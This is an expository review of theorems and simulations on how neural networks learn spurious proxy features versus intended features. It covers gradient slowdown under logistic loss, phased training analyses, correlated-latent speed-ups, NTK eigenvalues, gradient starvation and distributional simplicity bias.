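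A network that knows only x₃ should give probability 1 − ρ to the label that x₃ indicates. Its best output is therefore γx₃, where φ(γ) = 1 − ρ. Solving for γ gives the log-odds:

γ = log((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Suppose some neurons already produce this output and the others contribute almost nothing. Take one weight in the others, and let G be the derivative of the network's output with respect to it. The push on the weight is the average of φ(−margin)·y·G. Qiu and colleagues' calculation then goes as follows:

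1. On majority examples the margin is γ, so the strength is φ(−γ) = ρ.
2. On minority examples the margin is −γ, so the strength is φ(γ) = 1 − ρ.
3. Majority examples make up 1 − ρ of the data and minority examples ρ, so the average push is (1 − ρ)·ρ·E_maj[yG] + ρ·(1 − ρ)·E_min[yG].
4. The two coefficients are equal. The push is therefore 2ρ(1 − ρ)·E_bal[yG], where E_bal is the average over balanced data, half majority and half minority.
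5. Without a proxy (ρ = ½), the output is near zero, every example has strength ½, and the push is ½·E_bal[yG].
6. Dividing the fourth line by the fifth gives 4ρ(1 − ρ).

| ρ | Best proxy-only output, γ | Gradient relative to no proxy, 4ρ(1 − ρ) | Gradient shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.04 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.004 | 250 |

The fourth step implies that the two groups contribute equally to the gradient. At ρ = 0.1, for example, the majority group has nine times as many examples, but each minority example contributes nine times as much. The remaining neurons therefore train as if on balanced data, where x₃ is useless. They move in the same direction as they would without a proxy, only more slowly. This predicts that the proxy delays learning of the intended feature for any ρ above zero and blocks it only at ρ = 0.

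The delay is also longer when it starts earlier. The network learns the intended feature at nearly the normal rate until it has fitted the proxy. It fits a simpler proxy sooner, so a simpler proxy delays the intended feature more.

A larger step size would restore the size of the push, but it would also amplify the noise. The average squared strength of an example is multiplied by 4ρ(1 − ρ), falling from ¼ to ρ(1 − ρ), while the square of the average push is multiplied by (4ρ(1 − ρ))². To get the same ratio of signal to noise, SGD therefore needs about 1/(4ρ(1 − ρ)) times as many examples, or about 25 times as many at ρ = 0.01.

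### Why the proxy stays

Qiu and colleagues give two arguments for persistence, and both assume that the network has already divided into proxy neurons and intended-feature neurons.

First, suppose a proxy neuron's weight on x₃ is larger than its weights on x₁ and x₂ combined, and its other weights are negligible. Then x₃ alone determines whether the neuron is active. The gradient on its x₁ weight depends on the average of y·x₁ over inputs with x₃ fixed. Since y·x₁ = −x₂, that average is zero. The same holds for x₂, so the neuron never starts learning the XOR, and other neurons have to learn it. A small network may not have enough of them.

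The second argument concerns the output. Suppose it has the form γ_c·y + γ_s·x₃, so that γ_c is the strength of the intended feature and γ_s the strength of the proxy. The average loss is

−(1 − ρ) log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − ρ log φ(γ_c − γ_s)

For any given γ_c, some positive γ_s minimises this loss. At ρ = 0.1, this γ_s is 2.2 when γ_c = 0 and about 1.2 when γ_c = 3. A network with γ_c = 3 and γ_s ≈ 1.2 classifies every example correctly, but lowering γ_s would increase its loss, because the proxy makes the network more confident on the 90% of examples where the proxy agrees with the label.

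Under the logistic loss, the best proxy strength γ_s never falls to zero, however well the network has learned the intended feature. Qiu and colleagues write that γ_s would fall to zero if γ_c could grow without limit, but their own formula gives a positive limit. When γ_c is large, φ(−u) is close to e⁻ᵘ, and the condition for a minimum becomes (1 − ρ)e^(−γ_s) = ρe^(γ_s). Hence γ_s approaches ½ log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is half its original value and equals 1.1 at ρ = 0.1. The case for persistence is therefore stronger than they make it.

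The slowdown eases as the intended feature grows, as they found numerically. In the same limit, the gradient relative to training without a proxy rises from 4ρ(1 − ρ) to 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)), or from 0.36 to 0.6 at ρ = 0.1.

### A theorem that follows training from the start

Each of these lemmas assumes something about what the network has already learned, and Qiu and colleagues say they do not have an end-to-end analysis. Two years later, LaBonte and Muthukumar provided one for a linear proxy competing with the XOR, which is the running example with d coordinates.

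The baseline is an earlier result for the XOR on its own. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) showed that a two-layer ReLU network learns it in at most about log(d)/η steps of size η, with d examples times a power of log d in each batch. Early on, the output is so small that the neurons develop almost independently, and the XOR weights of many neurons grow exponentially. Later, neurons that have learned the XOR also gain larger output weights, which makes them grow even faster and outpace the other neurons.

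LaBonte and Muthukumar kept this network and training method and added x₃. Both layers train together, on fresh examples. Every neuron starts with input weights of total length θ in a random direction and an output weight of +θ or −θ. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- θ is smaller than a certain power of 1/log d.
- The batch size is larger than d/θ² times a power of log d.
- ρ is far below 1/log d.

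The proof tracks how much of each neuron's weight lies along x₃ (its proxy weight) and how much lies along the XOR direction that corresponds to the sign of its output weight (its XOR weight). It also has to bound the weights on the irrelevant coordinates.

| Phase | Steps, up to constants | Proxy weight | XOR weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | Takes the sign of the output weight | Hardly changes |
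| Ib | log log d / η | Grows to θ times a power of log d | At most θ/√d times a power of log d |
| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | Keeps growing, but more slowly | Grows by at most a power of log d |

In Phase Ia, the push on a neuron's x₃ weight is close to the neuron's output weight times (½ − ρ). A neuron with a positive output weight should respond to x₃ = +1, and one with a negative output weight to x₃ = −1. About half of the neurons start with an x₃ weight of the wrong sign. These weights are only about θ/√d in size, but the push is proportional to θ, so their signs soon match those of the output weights.

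**Phase Ib.** From then on, a neuron's proxy weight w grows by about η(|w| + θ) at each step. The XOR weight v grows by at most η|v| + ηθ/√d, ignoring powers of log d. Both can grow exponentially, but the proxy has a head start because the fixed term that starts the growth is √d times larger for the proxy than for the XOR, or 100 times larger with 10,000 coordinates.

The factor 1/√d arises because the XOR weight receives a gradient only from inputs on which x₁ and x₂ determine whether the neuron is active. With d coordinates of similar weight, this happens for only about one in √d inputs, whereas the proxy's gradient is not limited to such inputs.

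By the end of this phase, the network's answer equals x₃ on almost every input. The analysis up to this point works for any fixed ρ below ½, so LaBonte and Muthukumar have proved the claim about order for ordinary proxies as well as extreme ones. Nothing is slowing the learning of the XOR yet, and the proxy is ahead only because of its head start.

Phase II takes up most of the training. The margins cluster around two values, +m for the majority group and −m for the minority group. The proxy weight grows at a rate proportional to 1 − ρ − φ(m), which would reach zero at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), the same best proxy-only output that Qiu and colleagues derived. As m rises, the gradient from majority examples falls to about e⁻ᵐ, so the gradient toward the XOR shrinks exponentially.

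When the phase ends, the network's accuracy is at least 1 − d⁻ᶜ on the majority group and at most d⁻ᶜ on the minority group, for a constant C, so it gets nearly every minority example wrong.

### Why the proof needs an extreme proxy

The restriction on ρ comes entirely from Phase II. The network misclassifies minority examples with high confidence, so each contributes to the gradient at almost full strength, and their total contribution is about ρ. The proof requires this to be negligible compared with the majority's contribution of about e⁻ᵐ. Phase II lasts until m is about log log d, when e⁻ᵐ has fallen to about 1/log d, so ρ must be far below 1/log d.

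Requiring ρ to be far below 1/log d is demanding. The value of 1/log d is 0.22 for 100 coordinates and 0.07 for a million. In the running example, ρ is 0.1, which is about half of 0.22 and so not far below it. For any fixed ρ, however small, the condition fails once d is large enough. The theorem therefore covers settings in which minority examples become rarer as inputs get larger. It does not prove suppression for a dataset in which, say, 5% of the examples contradict the proxy.

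The theorem also covers only a finite training time. LaBonte and Muthukumar chose the length of Phase II to match, up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples that the XOR needs on its own. This suggests that the proxy delays the XOR past the point where the network would otherwise have learned it. However, if θ is a power of 1/log d, Phase II is shorter than Glasgow's bound of log(d)/η by a factor of about log log d, so the two theorems do not compare the networks at the same step. Neither theorem covers what happens after Phase II, so permanent blocking remains unproved.

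### Simulations with a fixed minority share

LaBonte and Muthukumar used simulations to study larger values of ρ. They trained networks of ten neurons on inputs with 100 coordinates, with a step size of 0.05 and batches of 5,000, without a proxy and with proxies of several strengths. When ρ was large enough, several neurons learned the XOR at around step 500. The proxy weights grew exponentially, then shrank, but did not disappear.

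The neurons also separated into two groups, one with large XOR weights and small proxy weights, and the other with small XOR weights and large proxy weights. The XOR group grew as ρ increased. Qiu and colleagues had seen the same separation in their own experiments and assumed it in their lemmas.

In a second set of runs, with 50 neurons, LaBonte and Muthukumar plotted the average margin of each group. At small ρ, the minority margin stayed strongly negative. At larger ρ, it eventually became positive, and the network classified both groups perfectly. LaBonte and Muthukumar call these results preliminary evidence, which seems right for such small networks. Still, in these runs the suppression in Phase II appears to be temporary when ρ is not tiny.

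### How long the intended feature takes to catch up

To estimate the delay, LaBonte and Muthukumar reduced the problem to one representative neuron with a proxy weight P, an XOR weight S and an output weight equal to P. Its margin is P(S + P) on the majority group and P(S − P) on the minority group. The neuron classifies minority examples correctly once S exceeds P, so the **crossing time** is when S = P.

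If S is negligible, P settles at √γ, where γ is again log((1 − ρ)/ρ). From there, S grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2ρ(1 − ρ)γ

The factor 2ρ(1 − ρ) is the one in the fourth step of Qiu and colleagues' calculation, and the factor γ is the square of the output weight. If S starts at S₀, the crossing time is log(√γ/S₀)/R. One unit of time is 1/η steps, or 20 steps at the step size in the simulations. For S₀ = 0.01:

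| ρ | √γ | R | Crossing time | Steps at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 0.396 | 13 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 2.14 | 0.091 | 59 | 1,200 |
| 0.001 | 2.63 | 0.014 | 404 | 8,100 |

The formula assumes that the proxy has already settled. If P also starts at 0.01, its growth adds roughly 11 to 13 time units at each value of ρ. This about doubles the total at ρ = 0.1 but makes little difference at ρ = 0.001.

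This model casts doubt on LaBonte and Muthukumar's suggestion, earlier in the same paper, that the proxy weight overshoots its resting value and then falls, allowing the XOR to grow. In the model, the proxy weight approaches √γ steadily, without overshooting. The XOR grows throughout, driven largely by minority examples that the network still gets wrong, and its growth pushes the proxy weight down.

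The crossing times are probably too optimistic. Between ρ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.001, the factor 2ρ(1 − ρ) falls 90-fold, but the crossing time rises only 32-fold, mainly because γ is larger for a stronger proxy. The XOR gets this benefit only if it grows in a neuron that already has a large output weight from learning the proxy. In the simulations, it grew in other neurons, and under Qiu and colleagues' lemma, a neuron dominated by the proxy gets no push toward the XOR. The model also treats an upper bound on the XOR's growth, from the Phase II proof, as the actual growth. The model's dependence on 2ρ(1 − ρ), which both papers derive, is more trustworthy than the number of steps.

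### Proxies that are stronger rather than simpler

A proxy can also be easy to learn because it is more prominent in the input, like a large patch of water behind a small bird. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang et al., 2023) analysed this case for a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same neurons to every patch of the input. One patch contains the intended feature with strength β_c, another contains the proxy with strength β_s, and a third is noise. Each feature is a single direction, so neither is more complex. The activation function is cubic instead of ReLU.

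Early in training, a neuron's weight along either feature grows in proportion to its own square. For the proxy, the rate is at least β_s³(1 − 2ρ), and for the intended feature it is at most β_c³, apart from shared factors. The network therefore learns the proxy first if

β_c³ < β_s³(1 − 2ρ)

When ρ = 0.05, as in Waterbirds, a proxy only 4% stronger than the intended feature satisfies this condition. Small differences matter because squared growth amplifies them. If two weights start at the same tiny value and one has a growth rate 10% lower, the slower one has grown only about tenfold by the time the faster one takes off. If the intended feature is stronger than the proxy, the network learns it first, even when the groups are unbalanced.

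This theorem allows a constant ρ, but it establishes only the order in which the network learns the two features. It covers training until the network has learned the proxy. During that period, the proxy reduces the growth rate of the intended feature by a factor of 1 − ρ at most, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The intended feature has barely grown by the end because it is slower to learn even without the proxy. Deng and colleagues find a worst-group accuracy of zero at that point, but a control run without the proxy would not have learned the intended feature by then either.

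Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved a related result, also about the start of training, for fully connected two-layer networks. In the first few steps, the proxy's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the amount of spurious correlation. If the majority group is large enough, the output alone distinguishes majority examples from minority ones.

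### What remains unproved

The largest gap in the theory is the rest of training at a constant ρ. No one has yet proved that a network that has fitted the proxy goes on to learn the XOR, or how long that takes. The proof of Phase II relies on every margin being close to +m or −m, which stops being true in the simulations at larger ρ. LaBonte and Muthukumar propose studying infinitely wide networks instead, where one can follow the distribution of neurons as a whole, but they expect this to be difficult.

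The separation into proxy neurons and XOR neurons is also unproved, and Qiu and colleagues regard it as an especially hard step. Their argument that the proxy persists depends on this separation, as does any confident estimate of the delay. So far, the evidence that a proxy survives after the network has learned the intended feature consists of simulations and calculations about idealised networks.

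The end-to-end theorem applies to two-layer networks trained on large batches of fresh examples, with inputs of ±1, one proxy and one intended feature. In Qiu and colleagues' calculation, half of the push toward the intended feature comes from minority examples, and that half lasts only while the network gets them wrong. If the network trains on a fixed dataset instead of fresh examples, it can memorise the minority examples, and the push from them then fades even though the network has not learned the intended feature. The network might then never learn the feature, rather than just learn it slowly, but none of these theorems covers that case.

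All of these results give the proxy and the intended feature separate coordinates or directions, so learning the proxy does not help the network learn the intended feature, as learning the easy term of a staircase function helps it learn the harder ones. Many real proxies may help somewhat, but less than the easy term of a staircase does.

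## Theorems in which learning the easy feature speeds up the hard one

A correlation between an easy feature and a hard one can also help a network learn the hard one. Bardone and Goldt (2024) proved this in *Sliding Down the Stairs* for a classification task with d input coordinates and two useful directions, one of which takes about d³ examples to find on its own. If the inputs' positions along the two directions are correlated, about d log² d examples are enough to find both. With 128 coordinates, and ignoring constants, that is about 3,000 examples instead of 2 million.

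### The mixed cumulant model

**Cumulants** describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first is the mean and the second is the covariance, which measures how much each coordinate varies and which pairs vary together. Higher-order cumulants describe the structure that the mean and covariance don't, and they are all zero for Gaussian data. For a single random variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the fourth cumulant is the average of its fourth power, minus 3.

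In Bardone and Goldt's mixed cumulant model, inputs labelled −1 are standard Gaussian in every direction. Inputs labelled +1 differ along two perpendicular directions, u and v. (The simulations add a third direction, along which the mean differs.) Each of these inputs has two **latent variables**, which are random numbers that do not appear in the data but help determine where the input lies. The first, λ, comes from a bell curve, and the second, ν, is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input's coordinates along u and v are

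x_u = √β_u · λ + noise

x_v = (√β_v · ν + noise) / √(1 + β_v)

where the noise is standard Gaussian and β_u and β_v set the strength of each signal.

The simulations use β_u = 5 and β_v = 10. With these values, x_u has variance 6 instead of 1, a difference that appears in the covariance. The values of x_v form two clusters around ±0.95 but still have mean 0 and variance 1, so only higher-order cumulants distinguish them from a standard normal distribution. The fourth cumulant is about −1.65 instead of 0.

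The classes differ along both directions, and each direction provides evidence that the other lacks, so neither is a proxy in the sense used so far.

### How many examples each direction takes

The theorems concern a single neuron whose weight vector has a fixed length of 1, trained on the correlation loss by online SGD, one example at a time. The results depend on the step size, δ/d.

| Latent variables | δ, roughly | Examples to find u | Examples to find v |
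|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/log d | d log² d | More than d log² d |
| Independent | 1/d | d² log d | At least d³ |
| Correlated | 1/log d | d log² d | d log² d |
| Correlated | 1/d | d² log d | d² log d |

The headline comparison, d³ against d log² d examples, uses a different step size for each figure. With the larger steps and independent latents, the analysis can't control the noise beyond about d log² d examples, so the theorem does not cover what happens later. With the smaller steps, correlation cuts the number of examples needed from at least d³ to about d² log d, or from 2 million to 80,000 for 128 coordinates. The rest of the gain comes from being able to use larger steps.

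Any fixed positive correlation between λ and ν is enough for these rates, though a weaker correlation worsens the constants. Tilting the directions u and v toward each other does not help if the latents remain independent.

The d³ figure is also specific to this algorithm. Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) studied the cumulant direction on its own in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*. They found that, under a standard conjecture, fast algorithms need about d² examples to tell the two classes apart. Their two-layer networks needed about that many.

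### How progress on one direction pushes the other

Let m_u and m_v be the neuron's overlaps with the two directions. While both are small, and ignoring noise, they grow at approximately these rates:

rate of m_u = 2a·m_u + b·m_v

rate of m_v = b·m_u + 4c·m_v³ − 2a·m_u²·m_v

The positive constants a and c depend on the strength of the two signals. The constant b is proportional to the average of λν, so it is zero when the latents are independent.

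Both overlaps start at about 1/√d. If b = 0, only m_v³ drives m_v upward, and at the start this is d times smaller than m_u. If b is positive, m_u increases m_v directly. Since m_u grows exponentially, m_v soon grows exponentially too.

The sample counts follow from these rates and the same kind of limit on noise as for a single direction. If b = 0, v behaves like a direction with information exponent 4, so learning it takes about d³ examples. If b is positive, both overlaps become substantial after about (d/δ) log d examples. Under the noise limit, δ can be as large as about 1/log d, which brings the count to about d log² d examples.

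The last term in the rate of m_v shrinks m_v, because the weights have a fixed length and growth along u reduces the weight along every other direction. With independent latents, once m_u has grown, this effect can far outweigh the tiny cubic term that drives m_v's growth. Bardone and Goldt note that m_v might then never move away from zero.

The proof of the speed-up also assumes that the overlaps m_u and m_v start with the same sign, which happens in half of all runs. When the signs differ, b initially pushes both overlaps toward zero. Solving the equations without their cubic terms suggests that one overlap usually changes sign and both then grow, but Bardone and Goldt did not prove this. They saw no such problem in wide networks, where some neurons start with matching signs.

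### From 10⁶ steps to 10⁴

For their simulation, Bardone and Goldt trained a two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons on inputs with 128 coordinates. In the correlated version, ν was the sign of λ.

The researchers also tested the network on Gaussian imitations of the data, with the same mean and covariance but no higher-order structure, to find out when it began to use higher-order cumulants. As long as the network relies only on the mean and covariance, its error on the two test sets should be the same. The errors separated after roughly 10⁴ steps with correlated latents, but only after at least 10⁶ steps with independent ones (the paper also gives a figure of 10⁷). Correlating the latents also removed the long plateaus in the error curve, making it look more like the curve for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

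Correlating the latents also makes v visible in the covariance, since the average of x_u·x_v in the +1 class becomes about 1.7. The neuron in the theorem could therefore find v without learning anything from higher-order cumulants. The Gaussian test set is important because it shows that the network in the simulation does go on to use these cumulants, and much sooner than it would without the correlation. Bardone and Goldt suggest that the covariance gives some neurons a head start along v, which makes the higher-order signal there easier to pick up.

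### Dependent latents and other training tasks

The easy direction can help a network learn the hard one even when the hard one can't be detected in the covariance. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) studied latents that are uncorrelated but dependent. In their main example, one latent, ν, is positive when the other, λ, is far from zero and negative when λ is close to zero. They used a one-neuron autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input.

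The effect depends on the **correlation exponent**, the smallest k for which the average of λᵏν is not zero. The easy direction pushes the hard one in proportion to m_uᵏ. For k = 2 or 3 and a suitable activation function, they proved that gradient descent on the exact average loss makes both overlaps substantial in a time proportional to log d. They estimate that online SGD would need about d log d examples.

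The activation function must be able to detect the dependence. In simulations with k = 2, a ReLU neuron found the hidden direction and a tanh neuron did not. For k = 3, the theory predicts that tanh succeeds and ReLU can fail.

The original speed-up also extends to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, proved it for a one-neuron denoiser trained on squared error. The counts are again at least d³ for independent latents (with small enough steps) and about d log² d for correlated ones. Fixing the length of the weights is important because a single neuron with certain common activation functions can otherwise shrink to zero and learn neither direction, although wider networks escaped this in experiments.

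Learning the easy signal first can work better than training on both signals at once. *Computational Thresholds in Multi-Modal Learning via the Spiked Matrix-Tensor Model* (2025) analyses data in which a matrix and a tensor, a higher-order array that is harder to learn from, share a signal. An estimate from the matrix can make the tensor easier to learn from. But when the tensor dominates the loss, gradient descent on both together recovers every part of the signal less well. Estimating the matrix first and then using the result to estimate the tensor avoids this problem.

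### Why correlation helps here but not in the XOR example

None of these papers explains why correlation speeds up learning in one model and slows it down in the other. The explanation below is an inference from their formulas, not a theorem.

One difference is that u and v each provide information about the label that the other lacks, whereas x₃ adds nothing once x₁ and x₂ are known. This cannot be the whole explanation, because u and v are both informative even when the latents are independent, yet learning v then takes at least d³ examples.

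Correlation makes the product x_u·x_v useful for predicting the label, because the product averages 1.7 in one class and 0 in the other. b comes from this difference. Correlation in the inputs isn't enough by itself, because if x_u and x_v were equally correlated in both classes, b would be zero and the easy direction would not help.

The running example has no such clue. The label times x₁x₃ equals −x₂x₃, which averages to zero, and the same is true with x₁ and x₂ swapped. The proxy is correlated with the pair but has no link to either coordinate separately, so a larger weight on x₃ does not push the neuron toward x₁ or x₂. In a staircase function, the target contains this link. Bardone and Goldt found that adding a product of the easy and hard coordinates to a target with independent inputs also made the hard direction faster to learn.

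The loss function is the other obvious difference. Under the correlation loss, an example pushes just as hard after the network has fitted it as before. Under the logistic loss, the push fades. To compare them, take the running example after some neurons have fitted x₃ as well as they can, and consider another neuron with no weight on x₃:

| Loss | Push toward the XOR, relative to no proxy | At ρ = 0.1 |
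|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 4ρ(1 − ρ) | 0.36 |
| Squared error | 4ρ(1 − ρ) | 0.36 |

The logistic result is from Qiu and colleagues. For squared error, the best proxy-only output is (1 − 2ρ)x₃. The average of x₃ for given values of x₁ and x₂ is (1 − 2ρ)y, so subtracting this output from the label removes a fraction (1 − 2ρ)² of the gradient toward the intended feature and leaves 1 − (1 − 2ρ)² = 4ρ(1 − ρ). The slowdown therefore occurs under both logistic loss and squared error, whose gradients vanish as the error does.

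The choice of loss explains much of the harm but not the speed-up. Early in training, when the network's output is small, the logistic loss is almost the same as the correlation loss. LaBonte and Muthukumar found that x₃ does not suppress the XOR during this period, but their equations don't show it speeding the XOR up either. Bardone and colleagues do find a speed-up, in a denoiser trained with squared error. Switching to the correlation loss would not remove all the harm, because a neuron dominated by x₃ would still receive no push toward the XOR.

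The theorems on help and harm also cover different stages of training. The analyses of correlated latents stop once the overlaps become substantial, so they don't show whether fitting the easy direction well weakens the gradient toward the hard one. In a network trained on the mixed cumulant model with the logistic loss, the easy direction might speed up learning of the hard one early and slow it later. The slowdown would probably be milder than in the running example, because the best rule based on x_u alone is right only about 70% of the time when β_u = 5, compared with 90% for x₃. Bardone and Goldt's simulation doesn't establish whether this slowdown occurs, because they don't state which loss they used.

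If this account is right, some proxies should help. Suppose x₃ agreed with the label on every example where x₁ = +1 and on 80% of those where x₁ = −1. The minority share would still be 0.1, and −x₁x₂ would still determine the label. But the label times x₁x₃ would now average 0.2, so a neuron that had learned x₃ would get a push toward x₁, and a larger weight on x₁ would strengthen its push toward x₂. This could reduce the number of examples needed only slightly, because a network can learn the XOR unaided from just d examples, up to log factors. Online SGD takes about d³ examples to learn a parity of four coordinates, so a proxy linked to that parity in the same way could save far more.

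## Other theories of which feature is preferred

In multi-index theory, a network learns a proxy first because the proxy has a lower degree or a smaller leap than the intended feature. This can't explain why a network prefers one of two features that are each a single coordinate. Other theories use different measures of how easy a feature is, such as its variance, the order of the statistics that reveal it, or the length of its description. Some of these theories describe the order in which a network learns features during training, while others describe only the trained network.

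### Variance and eigenvalues

In one example, a linear model has two inputs. The first is the intended feature, which equals the label. The second is a proxy with values +3 and −3, whose sign matches the label on 90% of examples. Both have leap 1, so neither is simpler, but the proxy has nine times the variance.

Under squared error, the speed of learning depends on a matrix of averages. The average squares of the inputs are 1 and 9, and the average of their product is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4:

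| | Intended | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | 2.4 |
| Proxy | 2.4 | 9 |

This matrix has two eigenvectors, which are directions that it stretches without turning. The stretch factors, or **eigenvalues**, are 9.66 and 0.34. After t steps of size η, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has shrunk by a factor of e^(−ηλt). The eigenvector with the large eigenvalue points mostly along the proxy, so the model learns the proxy quickly and then slowly corrects itself:

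| Time (in units of 1/η steps) | Intended feature's share of the output | Proxy's share of the output | Minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.61 | Wrong |
| 1.6 | 0.46 | 0.45 | Just turning right |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.14 | Right |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | Right |

Here the claims about order and slowdown hold, but the claim about persistence fails. The intended feature's share still reaches 0.95, but it takes 8.7 units of time, compared with 3.0 when ρ = ½. This slowdown doesn't require a hidden layer, and as the proxy gets larger, the small eigenvalue approaches 4ρ(1 − ρ), the same factor by which a fitted proxy shrinks the gradient in Qiu and colleagues' calculation.

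The proxy disappears only because the first input predicts the label perfectly. If we add noise of variance 1 to that input, the best linear rule multiplies the noisy input by 0.26 and adds or subtracts 0.59 depending on the proxy. This rule gets 89% of minority examples wrong, and more training won't help because training converges to it.

The same analysis applies to very wide networks through the **neural tangent kernel**, which measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output on another. In the limit of infinite width (with suitable scaling), the kernel stays fixed during training, and the network learns along each of the kernel's eigenvectors at its own rate. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, calculated the eigenvalues for a linear network trained on clustered data, where one cluster might be all the waterbirds on water. Directions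 toward clusters with more examples have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

Lim and colleagues also calculated how much each direction influences the trained network. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster with a share π of the data gets weight π/(σ² + π), where σ² is the average variance within clusters. With σ² = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets weight 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. With σ² = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. How much the preference for larger clusters persists after training therefore depends on the noise within clusters, much as in the two-input example.

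Their evidence from real images is weaker. They define a feature's availability as how closely its labels line up with the kernel's top eigenvectors, and its predictability as how well it matches the true label. In a pretrained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, shortcut labels for Waterbirds and celebrity faces had higher availability than the true labels. But they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so some of this alignment came from how the labels were chosen. In a cleaner test, they added a patch that indicated the label to images of digits, and its availability rose as they enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

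The kernel theory differs from multi-index theory once the neurons' directions start to change. With a fixed kernel and squared error, the error along each eigenvector shrinks at a constant rate from the first step, so it doesn't plateau and then drop suddenly. Learning one term of a staircase also never speeds up learning the next.

### A classifier whose bias changes during training

In *Bias in Motion* (2024), Jain, Nobahari and colleagues studied an exact high-dimensional counterpart of the two-input example, a linear classifier trained by online SGD on squared error. Its inputs form two clusters, centred on opposite sides of the origin along a proxy direction. A different direction determines the label, but it tilts slightly toward the proxy, so knowing an input's cluster helps predict its label.

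The classifier's overlap with the proxy direction settles in a time of about 1/(η(v + Δ)), where v measures how far apart the clusters are and Δ is the variance within them. The overlap with the intended direction takes about 1/(ηΔ). In one case, v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, and the proxy alone classifies 90% of inputs correctly. With 1,000 coordinates, the two times correspond to about 120 and 20,000 examples. The classifier first lines up almost perfectly with the proxy, and later with the intended direction.

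The bias can reverse more than once if the clusters follow slightly different labelling rules. In another example, 75% of the data belonged to a cluster with variance 0.1 and the rest to a cluster with variance 0.5. The classifier did better on the large cluster at first, because most of its examples had the same label. It then did better on the small cluster, whose higher variance gave it larger gradients. By the end, the bias was towards the large cluster again, because the final bias depends on a cluster's share of the data multiplied by its standard deviation, which was 0.24 for the large cluster and 0.18 for the small one.

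Jain and colleagues saw similar reversals in two-layer ReLU networks trained to detect rotated digits. The bias measured at one checkpoint can therefore be the opposite of the finished network's bias.

### Gradient starvation

Another explanation attributes the preference to the logistic loss, whose gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term **gradient starvation** for cases where a network learns rare features slowly because learning common features has already removed most of the gradient.

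In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined starvation. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength, in a wide network with a fixed kernel, logistic loss and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Because starvation is defined at the end of training, it is a stronger claim than slowdown, which Qiu and colleagues derived from the same fading gradient.

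Pezeshki and colleagues showed the effect in two dimensions by training a network of 500 ReLU neurons on two interlocking crescents of points. When the crescents overlapped horizontally, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. A small shift then opened a gap of 0.1 between the crescents, so that a straight boundary could separate them, and the network made almost no use of the vertical coordinate. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary. No training example contradicted the straight boundary, so ρ = 0 and the gradient factor 4ρ(1 − ρ) is zero.

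Their remedy, **spectral decoupling**, penalises large outputs instead of large weights, which stops the network from becoming too confident. They tested it on coloured digits, where the colour matched the label on 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still used colour, since it scored 9.4% on blank coloured images, the same as the standard network. But it had also learned the shapes, which now usually outweighed the colour.

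This benchmark is an odd test of whether a proxy blocks a better rule, because a quarter of its labels were deliberately wrong, which made colour a better predictor than shape in training. The method also raised worst-group accuracy on the celebrity faces from 40% to 83%, but with a modified penalty that had four settings to tune.

Limiting confidence doesn't remove every cause of shortcut learning. Lim and colleagues proved that in a linear network, as the penalty grows, the decision boundary approaches the one obtained by minimising squared error. That boundary still favours the larger clusters whenever the data within them are noisy.

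### Means, then covariances, then the rest

The theories discussed so far rank features by strength. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed ranking them by the kind of statistic that reveals them. They conjectured a **distributional simplicity bias**, in which a classifier first uses differences between the class means, then differences in the covariances, and only later higher-order cumulants.

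They derived this sequence for a single neuron. Its weights first point along the difference between the class means, then turn to account for the covariance within each class, and turn again under the influence of the fourth cumulants. The information that determines the neuron's decision boundary changes during training, but the boundary is always a straight line, so the function the neuron computes never becomes more complex.

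To test deeper networks, Refinetti and colleagues built imitations of CIFAR-10, trained a ResNet-18 on each, and tested all of them on the real images. The crudest imitation drew each class from a Gaussian distribution with the right mean and covariance. The others came from image generators:

| Training data | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|
| Gaussian imitation | About 50 |
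| Images from generative adversarial networks | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | About 2,000 |

A pretrained network and a vision transformer showed the same pattern. At the batch size of 128, 50 steps is about an eighth of one pass through CIFAR-10, so the network relied on means and covariances alone for a very short time.

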